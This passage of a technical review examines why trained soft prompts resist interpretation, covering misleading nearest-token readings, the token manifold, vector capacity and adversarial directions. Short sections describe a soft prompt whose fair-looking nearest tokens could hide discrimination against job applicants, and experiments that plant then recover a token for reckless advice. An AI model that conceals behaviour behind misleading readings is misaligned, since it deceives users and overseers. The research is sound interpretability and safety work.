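|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2: film reviews, 2 classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 0.6% | 98.1% |
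| SST-5: film reviews, 5 classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 2.0% | 94.2% |
| AGNews: topics of news articles, 4 classes | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.8% | 97.4% |
| Subj: subjective or objective, 2 classes | 90.5% | 89.2% | 1.5% | 95.9% |
| TREC: type of answer a question needs, 6 classes | 88.0% | 86.0% | 2.3% | 86.1% |

On four of the five tasks the overlap was above 94%, which usually means one wrong word, and the prompts lost at most 2% of their accuracy. TREC was the exception, perhaps because effective prompts for it are hard to learn. One prompt sorted news articles with 89.2% accuracy, though word for word it read as an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another, which rated films on a five-point scale, read as a line of C++ code.

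In one SST-5 prompt, "passive sheep" came out as "terrible sheep", and in the prompt that read as code, "terrible" replaced a piece of punctuation. Kongsomjit and colleagues list the five SST-5 labels as terrible, bad, neutral, good and great, so the wrong word is one of the answers the model has to choose from. This looks like the same tendency that put class labels among the neighbours of T5 prompts. In these SST-5 examples, the prompts with wrong words were also slightly more accurate than the ones that matched the text perfectly. But these are only a handful of printed examples, and another SST-5 prompt picked up "GoPro", which is not a label, so a reader would have no way of knowing which words to trust.

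### Length, model size and true descriptions

The overlap was lower for very short prompts. On AGNews, it fell below 60% with four tokens. With 14 or more, it was close to 100% and accuracy dropped little. This would be expected if training can spread the necessary change over many vectors, so that each has to move less.

Waywardness was easier to achieve in larger models. On SST-2, the relative loss of accuracy fell from 1.2% on the smallest GPT-2 (124 million weights) to 0.2% on the largest (1.5 billion). All four models compared are tiny by current standards, so the trend is weak evidence about models a hundred times larger, but it does count against the problem being an artefact of small models.

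Khashabi and colleagues then tested whether the meaning of the nearby text matters. If it does, a prompt tied to a correct description of its task should lose less accuracy than one tied to an irrelevant sentence. They wrote five correct descriptions for each task and repeated the experiment. The average relative loss was 1.6%, compared with 1.5% for the irrelevant texts.

Among the irrelevant texts, random sentences caused an average loss of 0.6% and instructions for other tasks caused 2.2%, with the instructions causing the larger loss on all five datasets. A competing instruction apparently interferes a little more than a random sentence does. About half of the average loss for correct descriptions comes from Subj, where the loss was 4.1%. On SST-5 and TREC, correct descriptions caused much smaller losses (0.9% and 0.5%) than instructions for other tasks (3.3% on both).

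So the text the vectors sit near may keep some influence on the model, but five descriptions per task are too few to settle this. Either way, the differences are a percent or two of accuracy, and someone looking at a single prompt could not use them to tell a true reading from a false one.

### The room around each token

Khashabi and colleagues explain waywardness in two steps. The first is that a nearest-token reading discards almost everything about a vector. Every token has a cell, which consists of all the points that are closer to it than to any other token. Let $r$ be the distance from $E_i$ to the nearest other token embedding, and take any vector $v$ less than $r/2$ from $E_i$. For every other token $j$, the triangle inequality gives

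$$\lVert v - E_j \rVert \;\ge\; \lVert E_i - E_j \rVert - \lVert v - E_i \rVert \;>\; r - \frac{r}{2} \;=\; \frac{r}{2} \;>\; \lVert v - E_i \rVert .$$

Token $i$ is therefore still the nearest. The cell contains a $d$-dimensional ball around $E_i$, and the infinitely many vectors in that ball all have the same reading. A text of $L$ tokens has $L$ such balls, and each vector can move within its own ball independently of the others.

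This proof works for any true distance, but the researchers used the dot product for their own readings, and that isn't a distance. The conclusion still mostly holds. If $v$ has its largest dot product with token $i$, so does every positive multiple of $v$, so a token's cell is a cone from the origin. A token may have no cell if its embedding lies among the others so that some other token always has a larger dot product. Any cell that does exist contains infinitely many points, except in the borderline case decided entirely by a tie.

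The infinite number of points in a cell doesn't explain the results by itself, because even a tiny region contains infinitely many points, and a network could produce nearly the same output for all of them. The second step in Khashabi and colleagues' argument is that deep networks are very expressive with respect to their inputs, so even a narrow cell contains vectors with widely different effects. They cite theoretical work on network depth and their own finding that larger models are more wayward. They offer this as an intuition, and it doesn't prove that a given cell contains a good prompt for a given task.

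Classification also makes the search easier because it constrains an input less than matching a full next-token distribution does. If an input makes the model rank the correct label first by some margin, every input close enough to it does too. The prompts that solve a classification task therefore fill solid regions, and the experiment suggests that these regions overlap the cells of nearly any text of reasonable length.

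### Whether ordinary training has the same effect

The researchers started each prompt on the chosen text and penalised it for moving away from it, so unsurprisingly it still read as that text afterwards. The experiment proves that accurate prompts can have misleading readings, but ordinary training might still produce prompts with readings that match what they do.

Khashabi and colleagues remark that ordinary soft prompts also map to seemingly irrelevant tokens, but their measurements are of penalised prompts. Later work tends to cite the result more broadly. Kongsomjit and colleagues, for example, cite it as showing that nearest-token readings are often misleading or uninformative.

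Prompts with misleading nearest tokens are a security risk simply because they can exist. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company that sells a soft prompt for ranking job applicants and reassures its customers by showing them the nearest tokens, which describe a fair procedure. The prompt could still discriminate against a minority, and customers who tried it on a few examples might miss this if none came from the affected group. Anyone who downloads a packaged skill is in a similar position, because they can't rule out that its maker used a penalty.

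Recent work gives better evidence on whether nearest tokens help in understanding prompts that were not built to mislead. Zhang and colleagues trained their prompts on the task loss alone, with nothing to keep the vectors near the vocabulary. In all six models, at least 84% of the vectors still had their starting token as the nearest, even though the median cosine with that token had dropped to about 0.3 in five of the models.

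### How a vector can turn 70 degrees and keep its reading

In two or three dimensions, a vector that had turned 70 degrees away from its starting token would almost certainly be closer to something else. But suppose the vectors have 4,096 coordinates, as in the largest T5, and the vocabulary consists of 100,000 random directions. The formula used earlier for the best chance match gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln 100{,}000}{4{,}096}} \approx 0.075 .$$

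The best rival has a cosine of about 0.08, and the starting token, at 0.3, is still far ahead.

It helps to split the vector into an old part and a new part. Scale it to length 1 and write

$$v = 0.3\, e + 0.95\, u ,$$

where $e$ is the direction of the starting token and $u$ is a perpendicular direction that training has added. Squared lengths add up for perpendicular vectors, so the starting token accounts for $0.3^2$, or 9%, of the squared length, and the other 91% is new. For an unrelated token to become the nearest, $u$ would have to point towards it with a cosine of more than $0.3/0.95$, or about 0.31. Cosines between random directions in this space have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{4{,}096}$, or about 0.016, so this would be a coincidence of twenty standard deviations. The new part can point almost anywhere without changing the reading.

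Real embeddings cluster together, which shrinks the margin. But the calculation still shows that the result is not paradoxical, and that an unchanged nearest token is poor evidence that a vector has kept its meaning.

The same arithmetic could explain the families of related words that Lester and colleagues found. Suppose a trained vector still has a cosine of 0.3 with "technology", and the embeddings of "technology" and "technologies" have a cosine of 0.6 with each other. The vector's cosine with "technologies" is then about $0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.18$, more than twice its cosine with the closest unrelated token. Its five nearest neighbours could easily be "technology" and four variants of it, even if 91% of its squared length had nothing to do with technology. To test for this effect, trained vectors should be compared with the same vectors before training. Comparing them with random vectors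 would not reveal it, because random vectors have no starting token. The objection does not apply to the class labels that appeared after random starts, which remain the strongest evidence for nearest-token readings.

Zhang and colleagues also examined how each vector changed, by subtracting its starting vector from its final one. The changes in a prompt of 256 vectors could point in 256 independent directions, but their effective rank, a measure of how many directions they really occupy, was only 44 to 157. This was lower than in shuffled or random controls, so the vectors moved in partly shared directions. The movement of Pena's "bark" vector pointed towards "neigh", although its nearest token was still "bark". These results hint that a vector's movement may be more useful to read than its position. Zhang and colleagues caution, however, that their numbers describe how the vectors moved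 and not what the changes do.

### One reading for different tasks

Two experiments in *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* test the readings more directly, again without a penalty. In the first, the researchers trained prompts of ten vectors to make a small model add or multiply the numbers in a list. They trained one prompt for each operation with one-digit numbers and another with two-digit numbers, and the model gave exactly the right answer 86–100% of the time. All 40 vectors had the same nearest token, a rare symbol from musical notation, with a cosine of about 0.8.

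A reader could not tell the addition prompts from the multiplication prompts by their nearest tokens, or guess that either involved arithmetic. The prompts did encode the operation, since the model could often name it when the researchers asked in a suitable context. The researchers attributed the musical symbol to where a lightly trained prompt happens to be in embedding space.

The second experiment replaced trained vectors with their nearest tokens, which usually lowers performance. This loss is called the discretisation gap. The trained prompts were one to three vectors long and helped a vision-language model detect objects in unfamiliar kinds of images. *Your Model Already Knows* claims in its main text that the prompts kept most of their improvement after the replacement, but the detailed results are weaker. Every prompt scored zero on one dataset. On six of the other eight, the replaced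 prompts beat the unprompted model and kept about a third of the improvement. On the remaining two, they did worse than the unprompted model.

Even the third is uncertain. The scores come from single training runs, and when the researchers retrained the prompts with other random seeds, the standard deviation averaged 28% of the score. The vectors also started at the embedding of a space character, and the nearest token was usually still the space, so replacing such a vector with its nearest token undoes the training. To show that the nearest tokens cause the remaining improvement, one would have to compare them with untrained spaces in the same position.

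### The same text with and without the behaviour

The mathematics prompt that Zhang and colleagues studied in detail is for a student model, a version of the open GPT-OSS. The teacher is the same model after further reinforcement learning. Unlike the vectors of the other five prompts, this prompt's vectors hardly changed direction. Their cosine with the starting tokens was 0.999, an angle of less than three degrees.

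The researchers took 100 mathematics questions that they had kept out of training. The teacher, the student and the student with the soft prompt each answered every question twice. Every model then read the same written answers, and at each position the researchers compared its next-token distribution with the teacher's. For a model $A$, they computed the share of the gap between student $S$ and teacher $T$ that it closes:

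$$G(A) = 100\left(1 - \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(T \,\Vert\, A)}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(T \,\Vert\, S)}\right) .$$

The student scores 0 by definition, and a perfect imitation of the teacher scores 100. On the teacher's answers, the soft prompt reduced the KL divergence from 0.225 to 0.030, closing 86.8% of the gap. On answers the student generated, with or without the soft prompt, it closed 86.5%, so the effect doesn't depend on which model generated the text.

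Before any training, the starting vectors closed 2% of the gap. This is a problem for the nearest-token reading because at least 84% of the trained vectors have the same nearest token as when they started. Their direction changed so little that the true share is probably close to 100%. The text read off the trained prompt is therefore nearly the same string of arbitrary tokens that it started as. That string does almost nothing when given as ordinary tokens, but the trained vectors that read as nearly the same string make the student behave much like its teacher.

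These prompts became wayward without a penalty, which answers half of the objection to the 2021 experiment. The other half stands, because these prompts also started on real tokens, and a random start might have led to a different reading. But starting on real tokens is common practice, so the result applies to many of the soft prompts people train.

### Telling the model to check its work

If the soft prompt only makes the model check its results, a written instruction to check them should work about as well. The researchers replaced the soft prompt with three written instructions, one of them a neutral control, and separately raised the model's reasoning effort from medium to high.

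| Change to the student | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Trained soft prompt | 86.8% |
| The same prompt before training | 2% |
| Instruction to question and check every intermediate result | 2.1% |
| Longer instruction, also asking for a second method and edge cases | 1.6% |
| Neutral instruction to read the problem carefully and answer | 1.1% |
| High reasoning effort | 0.0% |

Asking the model to check its work had about the same effect as the arbitrary tokens the soft prompt started from. The neutral instruction, which doesn't mention checking, scored only one point lower.

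The measure that Zhang and colleagues used is demanding for text, though, because it rewards a model for matching the teacher's probabilities word by word along an answer that is already written. A model that obeyed the instruction might solve more problems by checking its work, but gain little on this measure if it did so at different points and in different words than the written answer does. The test did not measure how many problems the student solved. This student may also respond weakly to any instruction in that position. Testing a written instruction known to have a large effect would have shown how much text can change its output.

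The researchers also tested how the soft prompt acts by blocking some tokens from attending to it. Attention is how each position in a transformer gathers information from other positions. When only the answer's tokens could attend to the soft prompt, 80% of its improvement remained. When only the tokens before the answer could do so, including those of the question, 33% remained. The two figures add up to more than 100% because the routes overlap. Most of the effect therefore arises while the model is writing the answer, and less of it comes from a change in how the model processes the question.

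The same vectors also contributed different information to different answer tokens. At one early layer, the researchers replaced the soft prompt's contribution to each answer token with the average over all answer tokens, which reduced the remaining share of the improvement from 80% to 28%. A single label for each vector, such as its nearest token, would have to summarise effects that vary between answer tokens.

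Zhang and colleagues note that the attention results come from a single soft prompt, without confidence intervals, and call the finer comparisons between routes tentative. The instruction test uses the same prompt. The difference between 86.8% and 2% is too large to be explained by the choice of 100 questions, but it may not be typical of other soft prompts. The other five models' vectors moved much further from their starting tokens, and written instructions might match those prompts' effects more closely.

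## Leaving the token manifold

One common explanation for unreadable soft prompts is that training moves the vectors out of the part of embedding space that language occupies or, more loosely, off the token manifold. In *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature*, Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023) found that soft prompts occupy regions distinct from those containing natural language, and warned that comparing the two directly may be misleading. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) restates this finding, saying that soft prompts are out of distribution compared with the token embeddings.

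If people can't interpret the optimised vectors because they leave the token manifold, keeping them on it should help. But the token embeddings are a finite set of points with no obvious surface to leave, so "token manifold" needs a definition first.

### Three meanings

An optimised vector can be "off the manifold" in any of these senses:

1. It equals no token embedding.
2. It lies far from every token embedding, or is much longer or shorter than they usually are.
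3. It produces activations in the model's early layers that ordinary text never produces.

Practically every optimised vector differs from all token embeddings after a single step of gradient descent. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) uses this minimal sense when it describes soft prefixes as real-valued vectors outside the token alphabet. Differing from every token embedding can't explain why some vectors are unreadable, because readable vectors can differ from them too. When Słowikowski and Majewski recovered text from GPT-2's internal states, their vectors ended close to the right tokens without having to match them exactly.

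Distance is a more serious candidate, but it has to be compared with something, such as the distance between unrelated tokens. Two vectors of length 1 with cosine $c$ are $\sqrt{2-2c}$ apart, so unrelated tokens, with a cosine near zero, are about 1.41 apart. In five of the six models that Zhang and colleagues examined, the trained vectors had a median cosine of about 0.3 with their starting tokens, which on the same scale is a distance of 1.18 if their lengths match. At that distance, a trained vector is nearly as far from its starting token as unrelated tokens are from each other, though the starting token was usually still the nearest.

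Other vectors, such as Pena's "bark" vector, are no easier to read even though they stay close to token embeddings. In GPT-OSS, the sixth of Zhang and colleagues' models, the cosine between the trained prompt and its starting tokens was 0.999. For vectors of equal length, that is a distance of 0.045 times their length, but the trained prompt had a large effect that the starting tokens lacked.

### Whether the tokens lie on a surface

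The word "manifold" suggests that the token embeddings have more structure than a cloud of points. A manifold looks flat close up and has the same number of dimensions throughout, like the surface of a sphere. If the token embeddings were samples from such a surface, one could measure how far a vector had moved from it.

Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested this by drawing a ball around each token and counting the tokens inside as the radius $r$ grew. On a smooth surface of dimension $k$, the count $N(r)$ grows roughly as $r^k$, so

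$$\log N(r) \approx k \log r + \text{constant} .$$

The slope of this line estimates the dimension, and a significant change in slope is evidence against a manifold. They also tested a looser structure, a fiber bundle, which allows the slope to fall as the ball grows. For example, a slightly thickened sheet of paper looks three-dimensional up close and two-dimensional from further away. A rising slope rules out the fiber bundle too.

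| Model | Tokens that reject a manifold | Median dimension, small radius | Median dimension, larger radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 68 of 50,257 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 33 of 32,016 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 40 of 32,016 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 54 of 50,254 | 108 | 5 |

Only about one token in a thousand fails the test. The significance threshold was also one in a thousand, so without a correction for multiple testing, chance alone would produce about 50 rejections in GPT-2 and 32 in Mistral. Robinson and colleagues state that their p-values account for multiple testing. Even if they didn't, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the smallest p-value in each model. For GPT-2 it is about $3 \times 10^{-8}$, which is still only 0.0015 when multiplied by the 50,257 tests.

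The test also assumes a limit on how sharply the surface bends. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that a more tightly curved manifold could fit the data, but distances measured along it would be numerically unstable. In practice, researchers have to measure the distance from a vector to individual tokens, because they have no reliable surface to measure from.

The dimension estimates help explain why gradient descent leaves the cloud so easily. At the larger radius, the tokens around a typical GPT-2 token spread in about 14 of the 768 dimensions. A step in a random direction would have, on average, $14/768$, or 2%, of its squared length along those 14. Gradients aren't random, but nothing in the usual loss favours the directions in which tokens lie. At the smaller radius the share is about half, so how quickly a vector leaves the cloud depends on the scale considered.

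### Why length matters

Training can also change a vector's length. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained embeddings for new words in a frozen model and noticed that some became unusually long. They tried adding a penalty to keep the lengths around 1, which tended to improve performance somewhat when they trained with several prompt templates. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, adapted the penalty to each model's vocabulary:

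$$\lambda \max(0, \lVert v \rVert - m)^2 , \qquad \lambda = 0.1 .$$

Here $m$ is the median length of the model's token embeddings. A vector shorter than $m$ incurs no penalty.

It may seem odd that length has any effect, since most language models normalise the vector that each layer reads. But GPT-2, Llama and GPT-OSS don't normalise the running sum to which each layer adds its output. Suppose the input vector is $e$ and the first layer adds $u$. Now multiply $e$ by $a$ and leave the surrounding tokens alone. Normalisation removes $a$ from what the layer reads, so the layer still adds the same $u$ (in GPT-2, which adds a position vector first, this holds only approximately). The sum changes from

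$$e + u \quad\text{to}\quad a e + u .$$

The next layer normalises this sum, and its direction does depend on $a$. If $e$ and $u$ are perpendicular and both have length 1, the first layer turns the vector by 45 degrees when $a = 1$ but by less than 6 degrees when $a = 10$. A very long vector can therefore pass through many layers almost unchanged, and the other positions keep receiving nearly the same content from it. A very short vector loses its original direction almost at once. An unusual length is one way to produce unusual activations.

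ModernBERT, the model in Pena's main experiment, is an exception because it normalises the embeddings before the running sum begins. An unusual length therefore can't explain the "bark" result. It might help explain the GPT-OSS prompt, because a cosine of 0.999 rules out a large change of direction but allows any change of length. Rescaling the trained vectors to their starting lengths and running the model again would show how much of the effect remains.

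Controlling a vector's length doesn't make it equivalent to ordinary words. Africa and Holmes trained a new token to stand for an undesired behaviour, such as reckless advice, then fine-tuned models to show that behaviour when the token was present. They then removed the token and tried to bring the behaviour back with 21 typed prompts, including plain descriptions of it. On the sports and finance tasks, the best prompt raised the danger score, which runs from 0 to 1, by at most 0.02 above the original model's. The increase was small partly because the fine-tuning also included well-behaved answers under other prompts.

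But typed prompts could sometimes restore the behaviour. Africa and Holmes searched for such prompts using gradients, which requires access to the weights. On Gemma, this restored the behaviour nearly as much as in a comparison model trained with an English label, and on OLMo about half as much. It failed on Qwen. The successful prompts were highly irregular, asked directly for bad advice, or both. At least on Gemma, real tokens could still produce the behaviour after the token was removed, but the sort of text people normally write could not.

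### How much one vector can hold

A nearest-token reading can also fail because the vector contains more information than a single token can express. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) placed one vector before each text and trained it separately until the frozen model could predict the text from it. With a single vector, Llama-3.1-8B could predict passages of up to 1,568 tokens with more than 99% accuracy, given the correct preceding tokens at each step.

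The model could predict some of those tokens without the vector, so Kuratov and colleagues measured the vector's contribution by comparing predictions with and without it. On passages from books, the vector added about 1,094 correct tokens and reduced the model's uncertainty by about 4,866 bits. It also worked on random sequences of words, up to 792 tokens long, so the model wasn't simply recalling books from its training data.

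The name of one token carries far less information. Llama-3.1-8B has 128,256 tokens, so picking one out takes at most

$$\log_2 128{,}256 \approx 17 \text{ bits} .$$

Reading off the nearest token could therefore recover at most about 0.35% of the 4,866 bits, wherever the vector lay. Moving the vector closer to the vocabulary would not help unless it also removed most of the content. Soft prompts for a simple task probably need far fewer bits than a stored passage, but they can easily need more than 17 per vector.

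In theory, a vector can encode even more text. A vector of $d$ numbers stored at $b$ bits each can take at most $2^{db}$ values, so it can encode at most $db/\log_2 V$ tokens, where $V$ is the vocabulary size. For Llama-3.2-1B, with 2,048 numbers of 16 bits, the limit is about 1,931 tokens. Kuratov and colleagues reached 512 tokens with one vector and 7,168 with sixteen.

### The space between tokens

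Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, suggest another reason why optimised vectors are unreadable. A transformer is trained only on vocabulary tokens, not on the continuous space between them, so its behaviour there may be "highly jagged and unruly". On this view, an optimised vector works by exploiting a region where the model's responses have no sensible pattern.

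The premise is a little too strong, because token embeddings move throughout training, so the network has processed each token at many slightly different points in embedding space. GPT-2 also adds a position vector to each token embedding. With 50,257 tokens and 1,024 positions, its first layer can receive about 51 million different vectors even after training. Still, all these inputs cover only a tiny part of the space.

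Images are a much better counterexample, because the vectors that represent them in a language model don't have to resemble any token embedding. In a vision-language model, an image encoder turns a picture into a set of vectors, and a projection converts them to the length that the language model accepts. The language model then processes them alongside its token embeddings. Even if the language model was trained only on text and its weights stay frozen, training the projection, sometimes together with the encoder, can be enough for the model to describe pictures and answer questions about them.

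The projection also works on pictures outside its training set. The language model's behaviour must therefore be fairly regular in this region, although it never trained on vectors from there. If it responded erratically throughout the region, small differences between pictures would produce unrelated descriptions, and no projection could generalise. Researchers have done something similar with graphs (networks of nodes and links). *Modeling Code* (2025) describes soft prompting as learning to map inputs into an existing model's input space, and cites work that uses a graph neural network to produce the vectors.

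These examples refute the general claim that a model can't interpret vectors outside its vocabulary. They don't show that every point between tokens is usable, because training finds a projection that suits the frozen model and so selects a region where the model behaves well. They also show that reading a vector through its nearest tokens is different from having the model describe it, since the nearest tokens to an image vector may be arbitrary even when the model can describe the picture.

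### Activations that text does not produce

Soft prompts can behave regularly outside the vocabulary and still act on the model differently from text. In *The Geometry of Prompting*, Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) generated 1,000 sentences labelled for sentiment, topic and intent, and compared several ways of prompting a model to classify them. At each layer, they measured how easily a linear classifier could separate the five categories for each type of label. Worked examples in the prompt made the categories easier to separate in the activations for the sentence itself, with the effect peaking around layer 12. A soft prompt produced no such peak and mainly affected later layers.

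Written instructions also changed the sentence's intermediate activations very little, so the missing peak distinguishes soft prompts from examples more than from text in general. The soft prompt differed more clearly from both kinds of text at the last token, where the model produces its answer. It improved the separation there too, but at later layers than instructions or examples did. These measurements cover only the sentence and the last token, so they don't show whether the activations at the soft prompt's own positions are unusual.

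*Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026), an informal write-up on a researcher's website, measured those directly. The researcher trained four vectors to make Google's Gemma 3 4B behave as if it had been told "Be concise". In one version the vectors stood before the user's message, and in the other they filled the gap in short commands such as "Be ___" and "You should ___". The two versions imitated the instruction about equally well, closing 97% and 99% of the KL divergence from the target.

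A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text then reconstructed the activations. A large reconstruction error suggests that text rarely produces such activations. At layer 17, in the middle of the network, the error for vectors before the message was roughly 50 times the error for random tokens. Random tokens are nonsense, so a lack of meaning alone isn't enough to cause such a large error. For vectors inside a command, the error was closer to the random-token level.

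The model could also describe the vectors much better when they had trained inside a command. It answered "Be concise", whereas its descriptions of the other version were mostly wrong. This fits the idea that unusual activations prevent the model from saying what a vector means. The evidence is weaker for the claim that vectors trained inside a command activate the same features as the text they imitate:

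| Target behaviour | Active features for the target | Shared by vectors before the message | Shared by vectors inside a command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise answers | 532 | 5 | 36 |
| Answers in Spanish | 210 | 10 | 27 |
| Literary narrator | 3,579 | 21 | 73 |

The overlap increased every time, but most of the target's features were still missing. The researcher created the narrator target by changing the model's activations directly, not by writing an instruction. The soft prompts imitated it less closely, closing 76% of the gap when placed before the message and 66% when placed inside a command.

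### Cause or accompaniment

For nearest-token readings, leaving the manifold seems to accompany unreadability more than cause it. The "bark" vector stayed near its token, and its reading was still misleading. Rounding a more distant vector to a token discards more of it, which can make the reading worse, but removing the distance would not make the reading faithful.

It is still unclear whether unusual activations prevent the model from describing a vector. In the concise example, placing the vectors inside a command both made their activations more ordinary and gave them a grammatical role that the model could already talk about. The Spanish example suggests that the role may matter by itself. Its activations were much closer to normal even when the vectors came before the message, but the model still answered in Spanish instead of clearly stating the instruction.

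To distinguish between the two explanations, one could train four groups of soft prompts on the same targets, stopping each at the same KL divergence. Two groups would go before the message and two inside a command. In each pair, one group would be trained with a penalty that keeps the early and middle activations close to those of ordinary text, and the other with a penalty that pushes them away. Gradient descent might find soft prompts that score well on the penalty's measure without changing the activations as intended, so one should check the result with a second measure, such as another sparse autoencoder.

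The model would then describe each prompt, and plug-in evaluation would test the descriptions. If unusual activations are the cause, the descriptions should improve wherever the activations are ordinary, including for vectors before the message. If the grammatical role is the cause, vectors inside a command should remain easy to describe even when their activations are unlike any that text produces.

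## Adversarial directions

An adversarial direction is a direction in input space along which a small step greatly changes the output without changing the meaning in a way a person would recognise. The idea comes from image classifiers, where a change to the pixels too faint to see can make a network misclassify an object. If gradient descent follows such directions through embedding space, the optimised vectors could be hard to interpret even when they stay near real tokens, as Pena's "bark" vector did.

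### How small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that even a linear model has adversarial directions if its input has enough dimensions. Suppose the output is $w \cdot x$, a weighted sum of $n$ input coordinates, and each coordinate may change by at most $\varepsilon$. The output rises most when every coordinate moves according to the sign of its own weight, $\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$. The rise is then

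$$w \cdot \delta = \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, n ,$$

where $m$ is the average size of a weight.

A ModernBERT vector has 1,024 coordinates. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of them, with weights of +1 or −1, and each coordinate moves by 0.02. In the worst case, every move shifts the output in the same direction, for a total of $0.02 \times 1{,}024$, or about 20. If the signs of the moves are random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift is $0.02 \times \sqrt{1{,}024}$, or about 0.6. Both steps cover the same distance, but the worst-case step has 32 times the effect. Smaller weights reduce both shifts, but the ratio for $n$ coordinates is still $\sqrt{n}$ if the weights are equal in size. The seven word vectors of Pena's prompt have 7,168 coordinates in total, so their ratio is about 85.

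Random noise therefore does little to reveal these directions, and training on it does little to protect against them. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, and it misclassified 89.4% of images with worst-case perturbations. Training on randomly perturbed images hardly changed this error rate (86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the noise), while training on worst-case perturbations cut it to 17.9%.

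In a deep network the gradient takes the place of $w$, provided the step is small enough for the network to be roughly linear. Gradient descent is thus a procedure for finding adversarial directions. Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed their images by $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)$, where $J$ is the loss, and Adam's first step has the same form. After one step $\hat m_1 = g_1$ and $\hat v_1 = g_1^2$, so the update is

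$$-\alpha\, \frac{g_1}{|g_1|} = -\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_1) ,$$

with a minus sign because Adam lowers the loss and the attack raises it. In Pena's Llama runs nearly every coordinate moved by less than the 0.02 of the example above, and the output still came close to the target.

This procedure doesn't favour directions that mean something to a person, even when the model is simple. Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a logistic regression, a linear model with one weight per pixel, to tell 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6%, and the worst-case perturbation raised it to 99%. That perturbation is easy to describe, since it is just the sign of each weight, but people see no obvious connection between it and either digit.

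The linear account is only approximate. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that, in networks made of many linear pieces, an image and its adversarial version usually lie on different pieces. Adversarial directions also crossed more pieces than random ones did. The network is therefore usually not exactly linear between the two images, so the formula can't give the exact size of the effect. But the gradient is still the steepest direction at the starting point, and a multi-step optimiser recomputes it at each step.

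### Flaws or features

Researchers long tended to treat adversarial examples as aberrations caused by the high dimension of the input or by chance patterns in the training data. If that is right, much of an optimised vector's movement has no meaning. One could measure the vector's effects but could not explain them by describing what the vector represents.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the perturbations change features the classifier has good reason to use. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst permitted perturbation:

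$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,y\, f(x)\,\right] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\,\inf_{\delta}\; y\, f(x+\delta)\,\right] \ge \gamma > 0 .$$

A non-robust feature helps to classify ordinary images, but people don't notice it, and a tiny change to the image can reverse it.

To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image slightly until a standard classifier assigned it to another class, then relabelled it with that class. An image that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier only on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. If the perturbations had been quirks of the first classifier, the new one should have learnt nothing about real cats. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, it got 63.3% right when the new labels were chosen at random, compared with 95.3% for normal training and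 10% for guessing. It still got 43.7% right when each class was given a fixed wrong label, so that the visible content was consistently matched with the wrong class.

Another of their experiments is close to what Pena did with sentences. They started from one image and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent until the network's last hidden layer responded to it and to an unrelated target image in nearly the same way. With a standard network, the result still looked more like the starting image than the target, much as the optimised "bark" vector still read as "bark". But a new classifier trained on such images, each labelled with its target's class, did well on ordinary test images, so the invisible changes contained real information about the targets. With a network trained to resist adversarial perturbations, the same search produced images that resembled the target.

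Whether a person can interpret an optimised image depends heavily on how the network was trained. If the same holds for language models, training a model to resist small changes in its embeddings might improve readability more than a better search would. Ilyas and colleagues also warn that constraints which make an explanation look sensible can hide features the model uses. A vector constrained to map to readable text might affect the model through something other than that text, as a wayward soft prompt does.

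Neither account covers every case. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that exploit no useful features. These examples don't transfer to other networks, and a new classifier can't learn from them. An optimised embedding could contain some changes that exploit useful features and others that don't.

### Many features in few dimensions

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose a mechanism inside the network. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if it gives them directions that are not quite perpendicular, which researchers call superposition. Suppose feature $i$ has a direction $v_i$ of length 1 and an activation $a_i$. The layer's state is $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$, and reading off feature $j$ gives

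$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j) .$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other features. It stays small on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once. But suppose 100 other features each have a cosine of 0.1 with $v_j$, and an optimiser sets each of their activations to 0.1. Together they contribute $100 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 1$, as much as feature $j$ would if it were fully active. Small contributions add up across features here in the same way that they add up across coordinates in the linear derivation.

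*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) had found that small networks became more vulnerable to attack as they packed in more features per dimension, but was cautious about extending this to real networks. Gorton and Lewis confirmed the effect in small networks and also showed that training these networks to resist attack reduced their superposition. In a larger image classifier, a strong attack raised the average number of active sparse-autoencoder features in the last stage from 126 to 351. They couldn't vary superposition directly in the larger network, so they couldn't measure how much of its vulnerability is caused by superposition.

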